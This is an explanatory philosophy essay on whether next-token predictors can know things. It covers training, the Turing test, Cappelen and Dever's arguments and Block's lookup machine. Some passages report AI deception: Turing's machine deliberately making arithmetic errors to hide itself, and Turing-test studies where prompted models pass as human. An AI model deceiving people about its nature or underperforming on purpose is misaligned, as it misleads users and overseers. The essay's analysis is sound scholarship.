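# Can a next-token predictor know anything? Knowledge, imitation and understanding in language models

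## What a next-token predictor is and what it would mean for it to know

A large language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, and people now ask them questions they would once have taken to an encyclopedia or a colleague. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether such a program knows the answers it gives or only produces the words that a person who knew them would produce. The disagreement is partly about old questions of what knowledge is and partly about how engineers build these systems.

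In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Shanahan (2022) imagines Alice asking Bob which country lies to the south of Rwanda. Bob says he thinks it is Burundi. Because Bob is often wrong about such things, Alice puts the same question to BOT, a question-answering program built on a language model. BOT also answers Burundi, which is correct. Alice might then remark that both of them knew the answer. Shanahan considers this harmless as everyday shorthand, but he denies that BOT "really" knows where Burundi is. To judge whether he is right, we need some idea of how BOT gets from the question to the answer.

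### Tokens, probabilities and the loss

A language model reads and writes text in units called tokens. A token is usually a word or part of a word, and the parts need not mean anything by themselves. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) describes a common scheme that splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" and replaces each piece with a number. The set of tokens, called the vocabulary, is built from a body of text before training starts. It never changes afterwards (*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, 2026). GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, had 50,257 tokens. Some current models have more than 200,000 (Pietsch, *Words as Difference Makers*, 2026).

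A next-token predictor assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the text so far. For the string "The capital of Germany is", an example from *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* (2026), a good model puts most of the probability on "Berlin", a little on words like "a" or "located", and almost none on the rest. To produce text, software picks a token from this distribution, adds it to the string and runs the model again on the longer string. It repeats this until it picks a token that marks the end.

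The software doesn't have to pick the most probable token, and Pietsch notes that the most human-like text results when it sometimes picks a less probable one. So a model can put 90% of its probability on the right city and still sometimes output the wrong one. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, insists on distinguishing the distribution a model has learned from any particular sample drawn from it. Anyone who asks what a model knows has to decide whether the distribution or the sample counts as its answer.

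The probabilities come from pretraining, the first training stage, in which a network learns to predict the next token of a very large body of text. The network is a long calculation with billions of adjustable numbers, its weights. During pretraining it computes a distribution for each position in a text, and a measure of error, the loss, compares that distribution with the token that actually stands there. For a text of N tokens the loss is

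L = −(1/N) × Σ log p(token | preceding text)

The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. An optimisation procedure then shifts all the weights slightly to lower the loss, and repeats this over text that often runs to trillions of words.

Suppose the text is "The capital of Germany is Berlin", and two models, A and B, have processed the first three words. The probabilities in this example are invented, and the logarithms are natural.

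| Token that comes next | Probability from A | Loss for A | Probability from B | Loss for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 0.02 | 3.91 | 0.02 | 3.91 |
| is | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Berlin | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| Average | | 1.57 | | 2.53 |

Most of A's loss comes from "Germany", and learning could remove little of it, because a writer may follow "The capital of" with almost any country. A and B differ only in their loss on the one token that depends on a fact of geography. Facts can therefore affect training even though the procedure makes no mention of them (how much a predictor must learn to get its loss very low is a separate question). But training compares predictions with the text, not with the world, so if the text were an old newspaper that gave Bonn as the capital, the same rule would raise the probability of "Bonn".

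### From predictor to assistant

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text and does little else reliably. If it is given only the question about Rwanda, the most likely continuation may not be an answer. Shanahan describes how developers worked around this at the time. They inserted hidden text before Alice's question, the opening of a made-up conversation between a user and a "clever and knowledgeable AI agent", so that a correct reply became the natural next line.

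Today engineers do most of that work in post-training, a later stage that turns the text predictor into an assistant. They train the base model further on example questions with good answers. Then human raters compare the model's outputs, and a second round of training makes the kind they prefer more probable. Another method, reinforcement learning on checked answers, doesn't need raters. The model produces many attempts at a mathematics problem or a piece of code, a program checks each result against a known solution or runs it through tests, and training makes the attempts that passed more probable. Models trained to reason in this way write out many intermediate steps before they answer. Keller and Eisenmann report that this improves performance on tasks involving logic.

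In pretraining, the right token is whichever one the writer put next. Training with checked answers changes that target. The model gets full reward for a correct result, even if nobody has ever written down its solution, and no reward for a mistake, even one very typical of humans.

Many products also give the model tools. The software around the model treats certain outputs as commands, such as a web search or a database query, carries them out, and adds the results to the text from which the model continues. This can greatly change how much the whole system gets right. Lin cites GeneGPT, in which a language model still worked by next-token prediction but was connected to the databases of a US biotechnology centre. GeneGPT scored 0.83 on a test of genomics questions, while language models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44.

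### What "next-token predictor" can mean

The phrase "next-token predictor" can describe what a system was trained to do, the form of its output, or how it works inside. People often use the phrase in one of these senses and draw conclusions that would follow only from another.

"Next-token predictor" accurately describes how base models are trained, but it is out of date for assistants. The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026) explained to a general audience that text prediction is one of several training stages. Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, make a related argument about function. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner, but it became a toy after its makers added colours and moulds for children. WD-40's makers designed it to displace water, and on the paper's account that is still its function, even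 though many people use it as a lubricant, because nobody reformulated it for that use. The paper argues that assistants resemble Play-Doh because engineers have optimised them to answer questions and give advice.

That seems right about what assistants are for, but it tells us little about whether they know anything, because making a model answer questions does not settle what its answers are based on. Shanahan held that his point about what a model "really" does still applies after later training.

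The phrase "next-token predictor" still correctly describes the output of the systems discussed here, but it tells us very little. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) points out that generating a document one token after another is statistically equivalent to generating the whole document, because the probability of a string is the product of the probabilities of its successive tokens. In the example above, model A gives "Germany is Berlin" a probability of 0.02 × 0.50 × 0.90, or 0.009, whether we treat the string as one choice or three. Similarly, a telegraphist sends every message letter by letter, whether she is reporting what she has just seen or copying a cipher she cannot read.

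The sense that matters for knowledge is the one about inner workings, which says that the network contains only statistics about which words follow which. Neither of the other two senses establishes this. The objective that shaped a system does not fully describe the system. Keller and Eisenmann compare evolution, where selection for survival and reproduction has produced animals that defend territories and form social bonds. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) call it the "redescription fallacy" to argue that because pretraining minimises prediction error, the system only predicts tokens and so cannot do anything as sophisticated as reasoning.

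When asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku could in principle rely on a stored association between "Dallas" and "Austin". Researchers traced the internal activity that led to its answer and found that Texas was an intermediate step between Dallas and Austin. The method works only on some prompts, so this result doesn't show how these models answer questions in general. Still, it is the right kind of evidence, and reflecting on the training objective could not have supplied it.

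It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and infer that a given model has rich inner processing because a simple objective permits it. Shanahan also anticipated this kind of reply. He argued that whatever mechanisms emerge inside a bare model, they cannot be sensitive to truth, because the model has no access to a world against which to measure its words. His argument is better than the slogan because he names a condition on belief and claims that the model fails it. Any answer to him must therefore address what belief requires, which engineering descriptions alone cannot do.

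### Which thing would be the knower

Suppose someone says that "the model" knows Burundi is south of Rwanda. There are several things she could mean.

She could mean the base model. Shanahan allows that a bare network stores or encodes knowledge, but only as an encyclopedia does. To say "Wikipedia knew that Burundi was south of Rwanda" is to use a figure of speech. He says that having learned that the word "Burundi" tends to follow certain other words is different from knowing where Burundi is. The comparison with an encyclopedia is fair for storage, but it fits less well when a network combines what it has stored to answer a question that no single entry covers, as in the Dallas case.

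More likely she means the trained assistant. Post-training, as Lin stresses, rewrites the same weights that encode knowledge and skills, so the assistant is not a base model with a filter on top. His example is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. The official app answers questions about the 1989 Tiananmen protests with refusals or the party line, partly because of the weights and partly because filters on the company's servers interrupt or overwrite the response. Outside groups have altered the weights so that the model answers. Some variants were trained further on factual answers, which may have added the facts. Others were reportedly made by finding and removing the parameters most closely tied to censorship, and if those variants answer correctly, the information was presumably there before. Something in the network may then have held the information while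 the assistant did not report it. It is unclear whether that something "knew" it, but the case shows that what is true of one candidate for the knower may not be true of another.

A third candidate is the character. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and that post-training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. A conversation with a chatbot is then roughly a conversation with a character in a story that the model generates. If so, the network may encode more than the character knows, as a novelist knows who the murderer is before her detective does. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, similarly argues that users talk to a virtual entity tied to the memory thread of a conversation, rather than to an abstract model or a piece of hardware. A fact mentioned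 in one conversation might then be available to one such entity and not to another, though both run on the same weights.

Last, there is the whole product, with its search engine, its files and its stored notes on the user. Lin distinguishes between what the weights encode, what is in the current text, and what is in outside stores until the software fetches it. The answer "Burundi" could come from training, from an atlas page that Alice pasted in, or from a search. Similarly, a person could remember the answer, read it off a page, or look it up. She may end up knowing it in all three cases, but only in the first did she know it before anyone asked. The hard case for machines is the trained assistant that answers from its weights alone, because it can't point to a page as the source of its answer.

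### What knowing would take

Most of the argument about language models concerns propositional knowledge, which is knowing that something is the case, for example that Canberra is the capital of Australia. Its object is a whole sentence, which has to be true.

Know-how is knowing how to do something, such as add two numbers or ride a bicycle. It shows in performance, and people often have it without being able to state the rule they follow. Philosophers dispute whether it reduces to propositional knowledge.

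Understanding means grasping how facts depend on one another well enough to explain, infer and handle altered cases. A child who has memorised a list of neighbouring countries may know that Burundi is south of Rwanda but be unable to say which way to travel from Burundi to Rwanda.

A traditional analysis takes propositional knowledge to be justified true belief, and *On eavesdropping octopuses and stochastic parrots* (Gomes and Shyam, 2024) adopts it in defending language models. The exact third condition is disputed, but it is commonly taken to include something that rules out luck. Suppose Bob had chosen Burundi by tossing a coin and then believed the result. He would have had a true belief about Rwanda's southern neighbour, but not knowledge. The truth of BOT's answer is easy to check on a map, but it is not clear that BOT has any beliefs. Luck is also a fairly concrete worry when software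 picks each token from a probability distribution. If "Burundi" had a probability of 0.3 and happened to come up, BOT's correct answer seems lucky in much the same way as Bob's.

These questions are pressing because language models often answer well. In their 2026 survey, Millière and Buckner report that leading models have matched or exceeded human performance on tests of graduate-level science, advanced mathematics, programming and professional knowledge. The models also reliably pass short, controlled versions of the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell the machine from a person. Millière and Buckner also report failures on slightly altered trick questions, though their example comes from a study published in 2023.

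Descartes thought it inconceivable that a machine could arrange words to give a sensible answer to anything said to it, and he treated this as a way of telling machines from people. That test no longer looks reliable, so we need to ask both whether a next-token predictor knows anything and whether its behaviour, however good, can show that it does.

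## The argument that imitating a knower perfectly is knowing

Three centuries after Descartes, the British mathematician Alan Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, proposed judging machines by the kind of conversation Descartes thought no machine could manage. He began with the question of whether machines can think, which he considered too meaningless to discuss. If the answer depended on how people commonly use the words "machine" and "think", an opinion poll could settle it, and he thought that absurd. He therefore replaced the question with one about a game.

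### The imitation game

In the game, an interrogator in a separate room exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman and has to work out which is the woman. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, while the woman tries to help, and her best strategy is probably to tell the truth. Turing then asks whether the interrogator would go wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. Later in the paper, the machine's opponent is a man. In the version now called the Turing test, a machine and a person each try to convince the interrogator that they are the human.

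Typing hides the players' voices and bodies, while the questions can cover almost any subject. In Turing's sample exchange, the witness solves a chess problem, declines to write a sonnet about the Forth Bridge, and takes about thirty seconds to add 34957 to 70764. It answers 105621, but the correct sum is 105721. Although Turing does not comment on the error, a false answer can be the best move in the game. He later says that a machine playing it would make arithmetical mistakes on purpose, because its accuracy would otherwise give it away.

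Turing's paper also contains a forecast, which readers often mistake for the test itself. He expected that in about fifty years computers would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) points out that those figures belong to a prediction about machines around the year 2000. The test has no fixed percentage or time limit. It compares how often the interrogator is wrong when a machine plays with how often he is wrong when a man plays. Turing also predicted that by the end of the century educated people would speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted. Their speaking that way would not show that machines think, for the same reason that Turing refused to settle the question by opinion poll.

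Turing also did not clearly offer a definition of thinking. He allowed that a machine might do something that deserved to be called thinking but was so unlike human thought that the machine would lose the imitation game. He called this objection very strong, but replied that it need not trouble us if some machine can win. So he treated winning as sufficient for his purposes, but not as necessary. Robin Gandy, a logician and friend of his, recalled that Turing intended the paper less as a deep contribution to philosophy than as propaganda to persuade people that computers were capable of intelligent behaviour. That is a reason not to read a complete theory of mind into it.

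### The sonnet examination and the polite convention

The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson raised the objection closest to the question of knowledge. In a 1949 lecture, he said he would not accept that a machine equals a brain until it could write a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt, and know that it had written it.

Turing replied that, if we take this demand strictly, we can be sure that a machine or another person thinks only by being that machine or person. This is solipsism, which few people can live by. Instead of arguing about it endlessly, he said, we usually adopt "the polite convention that everyone thinks". He expected Jefferson to accept the imitation game rather than solipsism.

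Turing also pointed out that teachers already use a form of the game without the second witness. In an oral examination, the examiner tries to discover whether a pupil really understands something or has "learnt it parrot fashion". Turing imagines examining a machine on a sonnet that opens by comparing someone to a summer's day. The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the machine says that it wouldn't scan. The examiner suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, but the machine answers that nobody wants to be compared to one. The examiner then says that Mr Pickwick might remind one of Christmas, and Christmas is a winter's day. The machine replies that the phrase means a typical winter's day, not a special one like Christmas.

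Turing thought that if a machine could keep answering this way, Jefferson would no longer dismiss its answers as "an easy contrivance". That phrase fits a device that plays a recording of someone reading a sonnet.

The oral examination suits our question better than the imitation game does, because the pupil doesn't have to imitate anyone. Each question depends on the previous answer, so a pupil who has memorised a short list of replies soon runs out of answers (a machine that stored a reply for every possible conversation would not). The examiner can also test what the pupil knows without first deciding what the pupil feels. Turing granted that consciousness is mysterious but denied that we must solve the mystery before answering his question. That seems right for ordinary claims about knowledge, since Alice can decide whether Bob knows where Burundi is without having a view on his inner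 experience.

### Three strengths of the argument

Turing wrote about thinking. If we apply his reasoning to knowing instead, it can support much stronger or weaker conclusions, depending on how we assume behaviour relates to knowledge.

On the constitutive reading, behaving like a knower is all there is to knowing.

1. To know something is to be disposed to say and do what a knower of it would say and do, in every circumstance that matters.
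2. This system has those dispositions.
3. Therefore this system knows it.

If the first premise is true, how the system produces its behaviour makes no difference to whether it knows, and an engineer who looked inside could not discover that it knew nothing. Behaviourists in the philosophy of mind, who analysed mental states as dispositions to behave, held something like this. Functionalists, by contrast, define a mental state by its causal role, which includes its connections to other mental states as well as to behaviour, so they can say that two systems give the same answers although only one of them knows. The second premise is also harder to establish than it looks, because it covers every circumstance that matters and any actual conversation samples only a few of them.

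The evidential reading treats behaviour as a sign of knowledge.

1. If something behaves like a knower over a wide range of questions, that is strong evidence that it knows the answers.
2. This system behaves in that way.
3. Nothing else we have learned about the system outweighs this evidence.
4. Therefore this system probably knows the answers.

This conclusion is weaker, and we may have to give it up when we learn more. But its defender can admit that a perfect mimic without knowledge is possible, and deny only that we have good reason to think this system is one.

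A third version is practical, and it is the closest to Turing's reply to Jefferson.

1. We treat other people as knowers because of what they say and do, and we have no better basis for it.
2. This system gives us the same basis.
3. We should not treat like cases differently unless we can name a relevant difference, and here we can name none.
4. Therefore we should treat this system as a knower too.

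At most, this argument would prove that we are inconsistent if we trust Bob but not BOT. BOT might still know nothing, because a reasonable convention can be wrong in a particular case.

Its first premise is also doubtful. When Alice takes Bob to know some geography, she relies on more than his conversation. She knows things herself, can see that Bob is the same kind of creature, and can assume that he has been to school and looked at maps. She can have these reasons without being Bob, so there is a position between solipsism and Turing's test, which Turing doesn't consider in his reply to Jefferson. This doesn't show that BOT lacks knowledge, but it does mean that we have less evidence about BOT than about Bob when both give the same answer.

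The readings differ on the case of an actor who repeats a geographer's answers from a hidden earpiece. On the evidential reading, his audience reasonably believes that he knows geography until somebody finds the earpiece. On the practical reading, the earpiece is a relevant difference, and the audience may stop treating him as a knower once they learn of it. A defender of the constitutive reading has to say that the actor never had the right dispositions, because he would have fallen silent if the earpiece had failed. This reply is plausible, but it makes knowledge depend on what would happen in conditions the audience never saw.

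### From answers to beliefs and goals

In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) defend the evidential reading at length, arguing that ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent, on a par with humans. They start with simple examples. When we ask ChatGPT for the capital of France, they say, it understands the question and tells us that the answer is Paris. If it names the wrong author for a book and we correct it, it acknowledges the mistake and changes its answer. They treat these as observations, just as a biologist can find frogs to study before she has a theory of what makes something a frog.

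From there they argue through a series of conditionals. If something reliably answers a range of questions about a subject correctly, it has some knowledge of that subject, and whatever has knowledge also has beliefs. Answering a question is an action, actions require intentions, and intentions require goals. Whatever can choose actions to suit its goals can reason. So accepting that the system answers questions soon leads us to accept that it has many of the features of a mind.

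Cappelen and Dever defend the most important step here, from answers to knowledge, against an imaginary critic, Adam, who agrees that Claude has told him the capital of Spain but denies that Claude knows it. They ask how Adam could ever find out what other people know. Teachers set tests because correct answers indicate knowledge. When we watch someone open a safe and conclude that she knows the combination, we also infer knowledge from success. If Adam accepts such inferences for people but rejects them for machines without giving a reason, he is engaged in special pleading. Cappelen and Dever also argue that Adam's view makes Claude's correct answer look like a fluke, whereas Claude's knowing some geography would explain the answer and lead us to expect more like it.

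The charge of special pleading is fair if Adam gives no reason. The charge about flukes is weaker, because Adam can say that training lowered the loss on a very large number of sentences about cities and countries. That also explains the answer and predicts further correct ones. It remains open whether this is an alternative to knowledge or only an account of how Claude acquired it.

Cappelen and Dever say they are not functionalists and do not take behaviour to constitute knowledge. They compare inferring knowledge from behaviour to inferring Jones's guilt from finding him standing over a corpse with a knife in his hand. He could be innocent, but that possibility alone hardly weakens the case against him. They say thought experiments such as the Chinese room, in which a man follows rules for manipulating symbols he cannot read, likewise show at most that our evidence could mislead us. A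 critic has to name a feature that people have and the imagined mimic lacks, explain why its absence rules out mental states, and show that language models lack it too.

This is the right demand to make of a critic. But the evidence against Jones is strong because innocent people are so rarely found in his position. We have no comparable record of how often fluent answers come from something that knows nothing, especially when it is a system trained on what knowers have written.

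### "Just autocomplete" and loose talk

Many critics think they have met the demand by pointing out that a language model is just autocomplete or a text predictor. Cappelen and Dever reply that "it is an X" never by itself implies "it is just an X". Michael Jordan is a basketball player, but it does not follow that he is just a basketball player. A van Gogh painting consists of pigment suspended in oil, and it is also an artistic treasure.

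A more careful critic adds the premise that text prediction fully explains everything the system does. Cappelen and Dever answer that nobody has shown this, and they ask whether "everything" includes understanding and answering questions. If it does, the critic has granted the system those capacities, and if it doesn't, the critic has assumed from the start that the system lacks them. The second half of this dilemma seems too quick, because the critic could mean that prediction explains every word on the screen, so we need not posit understanding as well. That would be an appeal to simplicity, which doesn't beg the question. But it requires the full explanation that nobody yet has, and without it the slogan proves little.

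Another way to resist is to accept that people say such things about chatbots but deny that they mean them literally. Shanahan treats Alice's remark about BOT as harmless shorthand. Cappelen and Dever test such views by considering how people respond when challenged. Someone who says that his refrigerator is angry with him will withdraw the remark when asked whether refrigerators can be angry, but someone who says that ChatGPT told her how to get from Heathrow to central London will stand by it and add that it gave her several routes.

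Talk about chatbots lacks other features of loose talk as well. If we say dinner will be ready "in an hour", we can tighten or relax the claim by saying "exactly an hour" or "roughly an hour". But "Claude roughly answered my question" describes how good the answer was and still implies that Claude answered. We can also say that Simon answered our question and so did Claude, which would be odd if the verb were literal for Simon and figurative for Claude. Cappelen and Dever think it even less likely that users are only pretending, as children do when they use leaves as teacups. Children get tired of the game and renegotiate its rules, which chatbot users don't do.

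These arguments make a good case that people sincerely believe chatbots answer them. They don't show that the belief is true. Most of the examples also involve telling, answering or finding an error, whereas Shanahan's complaint was about knowing. To get from sincere belief to truth, Cappelen and Dever claim that people are excellent at detecting minds. If pressed, they would put our accuracy at well over 99%, because we hardly ever treat a person as mindless or a refrigerator as having beliefs.

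The obvious counterexample is ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that produced canned replies by simple rules. Its best-known script imitated a psychotherapist, mostly by turning the user's statements into questions. People have credited it with human qualities ever since, a tendency now known as the ELIZA effect. Cappelen and Dever reply that nobody stays fooled for long. In one transcript, a company's vice-president who did not know he was typing to ELIZA called the exchange ridiculous after four of its replies.

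Even so, the figure of 99% comes almost entirely from easy cases. Suppose someone meets 500 people, 495 refrigerators and 5 fluent chatbots that have no minds (the numbers are invented). If she attributes a mind to anything that converses fluently, she will be right 995 times out of 1,000 and wrong about every chatbot. Until recently nearly everything that conversed fluently was a person, so we cannot tell from our good record whether we detect minds or only fluent conversation. To find out, we need cases in which machines talk well.

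### What judges in Turing tests look for

*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) reports controlled experiments of this sort. The first results circulated in 2025, and the published version adds a longer follow-up. In the original studies, 126 students at a Californian university and 158 people recruited online took turns as interrogators and witnesses. Each interrogator used a split screen to exchange messages with a person and a machine at the same time for up to five minutes, then judged which was the human. The analysis covered 1,023 games with a median of eight messages each.

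A machine's win rate is the share of games in which the interrogator picked it as the human. It should be about 50% if interrogators cannot tell the machine from the human. GPT-4.5 and LLaMa-3.1 played under two kinds of instructions. The plain version told the model that it was in a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator that it was human, and gave background information, including recent news. The persona version also told the model to play an introverted young person who uses slang and knows internet culture. Jones and Bergen chose this persona after trying five prompts on seven models. They included ELIZA to check that interrogators could recognise a weak opponent.

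| Machine | Instructions | Win rate, 5 minutes | Win rate, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | persona | 73% | not tested |
| GPT-5 | persona | not tested | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1 | persona | 56% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1 | plain | 38% | not tested |
| GPT-4.5 | plain | 36% | not tested |
| ELIZA | fixed rules | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o | plain | 21% | not tested |

Interrogators therefore chose GPT-4.5 with a persona significantly more often than they chose the real person. The longer study, with 396 games among 205 new participants, used GPT-5 instead because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5. Tripling the time did not help interrogators recognise the machines with personas. Turing's forecast is also a poor pass mark, as the table shows. Interrogators who faced GPT-4.5 with plain instructions were right 64% of the time, which is below his 70% limit, yet students identified that version reliably.

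So machines can pass for people in short conversations, at least with ordinary judges. The results are much weaker evidence about knowledge. The persona instructions roughly doubled GPT-4.5's win rate, from 36% to 73%, but they gave it only a manner and no new information about history or science. Jones and Bergen argue that prompting does not undermine the result, because every program needs instructions and because a machine can reach 50% only by seeming more human than half of its human opponents. That is a good defence of the claim that the models imitate people well, but it doesn't connect the imitation to knowledge.

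The lowest scores in the table are even stronger evidence that the test does not measure what a system knows. GPT-4o did no better than ELIZA, although GPT-4o can answer questions on a huge range of subjects and ELIZA can answer none.

The interrogators' behaviour explains why. They made small talk in 61% of games and asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. The reasons they gave for their verdicts most often concerned a witness's style of writing or the flow of the conversation. Some judged ELIZA human because they didn't think an AI would be so rude. Verdicts were among the most accurate when interrogators judged a witness human for lacking knowledge, for instance because the witness "didn't know something that any AI should know". A machine that shows too much knowledge can therefore lose, much as Turing expected of one that was too good at arithmetic. Jones and Bergen suggest that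 the test measures humanlikeness and doesn't directly measure intelligence.

It is partly true that to hide the right things, a machine must understand something of what ordinary people do and don't know, but a witness can hide a good deal without that understanding by dodging most questions and typing "no idea".

Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected a model to do worse in Finnish, which is less common in training data and differs greatly between its written and spoken forms. Thirty-six judges, with no time limit, each sent at least three questions to a person and to ChatGPT 5.2. The researchers had the model write its own persona prompt, which told the player to seem like a credible ordinary person and not to try to seem intelligent or helpful. Seventeen judges were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided. With so few verdicts, judges might still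 be moderately better than chance. The software also matched the length of the model's answers to the human's, which removed one possible clue.

The judges took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human author in 23 exchanges and were right in only 2 of them. One judge asked what advice the players would give their ten-year-old selves, and chose an answer with a missing comma and a casual verb form over one that recommended buying Bitcoin at eighteen. The model had written the chosen answer. Segersven and Henttonen conclude that the test shows whether a machine can pass as a member of a particular social world. They cite an earlier test among rock climbers, which a model failed even though it had the slang and the facts, because it could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training.

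Imitating a particular person seems to require more knowledge, since each of us knows things that few others do. Wellyanto and colleagues built a system from ten years of one researcher's messages and had the researcher's friends and colleagues try to tell the two apart. They chose the researcher over the system in 13 of 20 rounds, too few to rule out guessing. But the game gave players a topic, such as how to save a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper, partly to keep interrogators from asking things like what they had given the researcher for a birthday last year. The designers thought such questions would make the game trivial, but they are the obvious way to find out what a player knows.

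## Why the same behaviour may not show the same state of mind

Suppose a machine could answer even those questions, and any others a friend might think of. On the constitutive reading of the imitation argument, knowing is just behaving like a knower, so the machine would know what the friend knows. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the American philosopher Ned Block described a machine that he thought refuted this kind of view.

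### A machine that looks up every reply

Block wrote about intelligence, by which he meant having thought or reason at all. He first made the behaviourist's position as strong as he could. Human judges may be gullible or prejudiced, so he left them out and let the behaviourist assume that we can define a "sensible" reply without mentioning minds. An intelligent person may also be paralysed or choose to play dumb, so he required only the capacity to reply sensibly. On the resulting view, a system is intelligent in conversation if it has the capacity to give sensible replies to any sequence of remarks.

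People can type only a finite number of strings of sentences in an hour. Block imagines a large and clever team that lists every string in which one party's side of the conversation is sensible, perhaps by working out what one particular person, such as his Aunt Bertha, would say, and records the list on tape. When the interrogator types a sentence, A, the machine finds all the stored conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. The interrogator types C. The machine then finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, picks one and types its fourth sentence. This continues until the hour is up.

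If the team has done its job, the machine has a sensible reply to anything, so it satisfies the behaviourist's definition. Yet Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a good pun, somebody on the team thought of it. Block compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by passing each one's moves to the other, so the brilliant play each one faces is the other grandmaster's.

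Block accepts that things built differently from us can think. If we traded and argued with Martians for years and then discovered that their minds worked quite differently from ours, he thinks it would be crude chauvinism to call them unintelligent. He claims only that at least one way of producing sensible replies doesn't count as intelligent. If he is right, whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing behind it, a doctrine he calls psychologism.

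Looking up a stored answer does not by itself rule out knowledge. Someone who recalls that Canberra is the capital of Australia may only be retrieving a sentence she once memorised. But nothing in Block's machine records that Burundi lies south of Rwanda. The word "Burundi" occurs in a huge number of separately stored conversations. If a typist had put "Uganda" in one of them by mistake, the machine would produce "Uganda" after exactly that run of remarks and "Burundi" after all the others. When Alice finds out that she was wrong about a border, her answers to many questions change together. The machine's answers about Burundi do not all depend on a shared state, so it is hard to find anything in it that could count as knowing where Burundi is.

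A behaviourist might deny that the machine really behaves as a person would. Ben-Yami, in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not the nature of its processing, shows that it lacks intelligence. The difference might show in conversation about the news, because a tape that the team finished last year contains no opinion on this morning's events. Block anticipated this objection and replied that an intelligent being can be ignorant of current events, and that the team could write the replies of someone as isolated as Robinson Crusoe. His reply works less well for knowledge, because much of what people know concerns what is going on around them. But geography and arithmetic change slowly or not at all, so the machine would do as well as anyone on those subjects.

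### How large the table would be

We can estimate the size of such a table from a language model's vocabulary. A conversation of a few minutes is about 500 tokens long, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 50,000^500 strings of that length, or roughly 10^2349. Most of these are gibberish, which the team would leave out. But even if only ten tokens could sensibly come next at each point, 10^500 conversations would remain.

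| Quantity | Approximate size |
|---|---|
| Strings of 500 tokens, with 50,000 choices for each | 10^2349 |
| Strings of 500 tokens, with 10 sensible choices for each | 10^500 |
| Atoms in the observable universe | 10^80 |
| Bits in a model with a trillion weights of 16 bits each | 10^13 |

Nobody could build this table, and no language model contains one. The computer scientist Stuart Shieber thinks this matters a great deal. In a 2015 blog post, *In Support of Behavioral Tests of Intelligence*, he calls the possibility that a machine has merely memorised its answers the best argument against judging intelligence by behaviour. He gives his fullest reply in an earlier paper, *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007), where he points out that every extra exchange multiplies the number of conversations the table must hold. He estimates that a memorising machine the size of the universe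 could not keep up a conversation for a minute.

Block had considered the size of his machine too. He said a behaviourist could exclude it by requiring a system to produce sensible replies without a combinatorial explosion. But that condition is about what goes on inside the system, so anyone who adds it has accepted psychologism. Block also thought that a test of behaviour could not check whether a system meets the condition. Shieber replies that it can, because a system that passes a long enough test and fits inside the universe cannot be working from a complete table.

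Shieber also addresses the worry that any actual conversation samples only a few of the circumstances that matter. He borrows the idea of an interactive proof from computer science, in which a questioner asks randomly chosen questions until she is convinced of something, with a small chance of error that she can calculate. Suppose we credit a system with a general capacity if it would answer at least half of all possible questions correctly, and it gets three quarters of k random questions right. The chance that a system below the halfway mark would do so well is less than e^(−k/16), which is about 1 in 500 for 100 questions and about 1 in 10^27 for 1,000.

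This is a good answer to the worry about small samples, provided the questions are random. But examiners usually ask whatever occurs to them, and the questions that occur to people are the ones people have written about most often.

The constitutive reading still fails, because a single possible exception refutes a claim about what knowing consists in, even if that exception is too large to exist in our universe. In the same way, an imaginary bachelor with a flatmate is enough to refute the claim that being a bachelor consists in living alone. Shieber concedes that Block is right in principle. He defends the test as a practical sign of intelligence, and even there he claims only to have answered Block's objection, since another objection might succeed.

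In practice, language models have to compress what they learn. In *The Mimicry Trap* (2026), Gilestro gives the example of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, whose weights take up about 140 gigabytes. He estimates that its training text took up 4,000 to 15,000 gigabytes. The model is therefore roughly 30 to 100 times smaller than the text it learned from and cannot have stored all of it, let alone every conversation somebody might start.

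Gilestro acknowledges that models memorise some passages, rare facts and test questions, and that gzip, a common program for shrinking files, exploits repetition in a text without understanding any of it. So a model may retrieve one answer whole and work out the next, and we can't tell which it did from its total size. But compression does mean that a model can't store every answer separately, as Block's machine does. If it answers "Burundi" to thousands of wordings of a question, it has no room for a separate entry for each, so many of those answers must draw on the same weights.

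### Storms and sums

A critic can accept that a model works things out and still say that it only simulates knowing. In *Minds, brains, and programs*, which introduced the Chinese room, Searle (1980) remarked that nobody expects a computer simulation of a rainstorm to leave us drenched, and asked why anyone should expect a simulation of understanding to understand. Yet some simulations produce the real thing. If a computer simulates an accountant adding up a bill, it produces a real total that the customer can pay.

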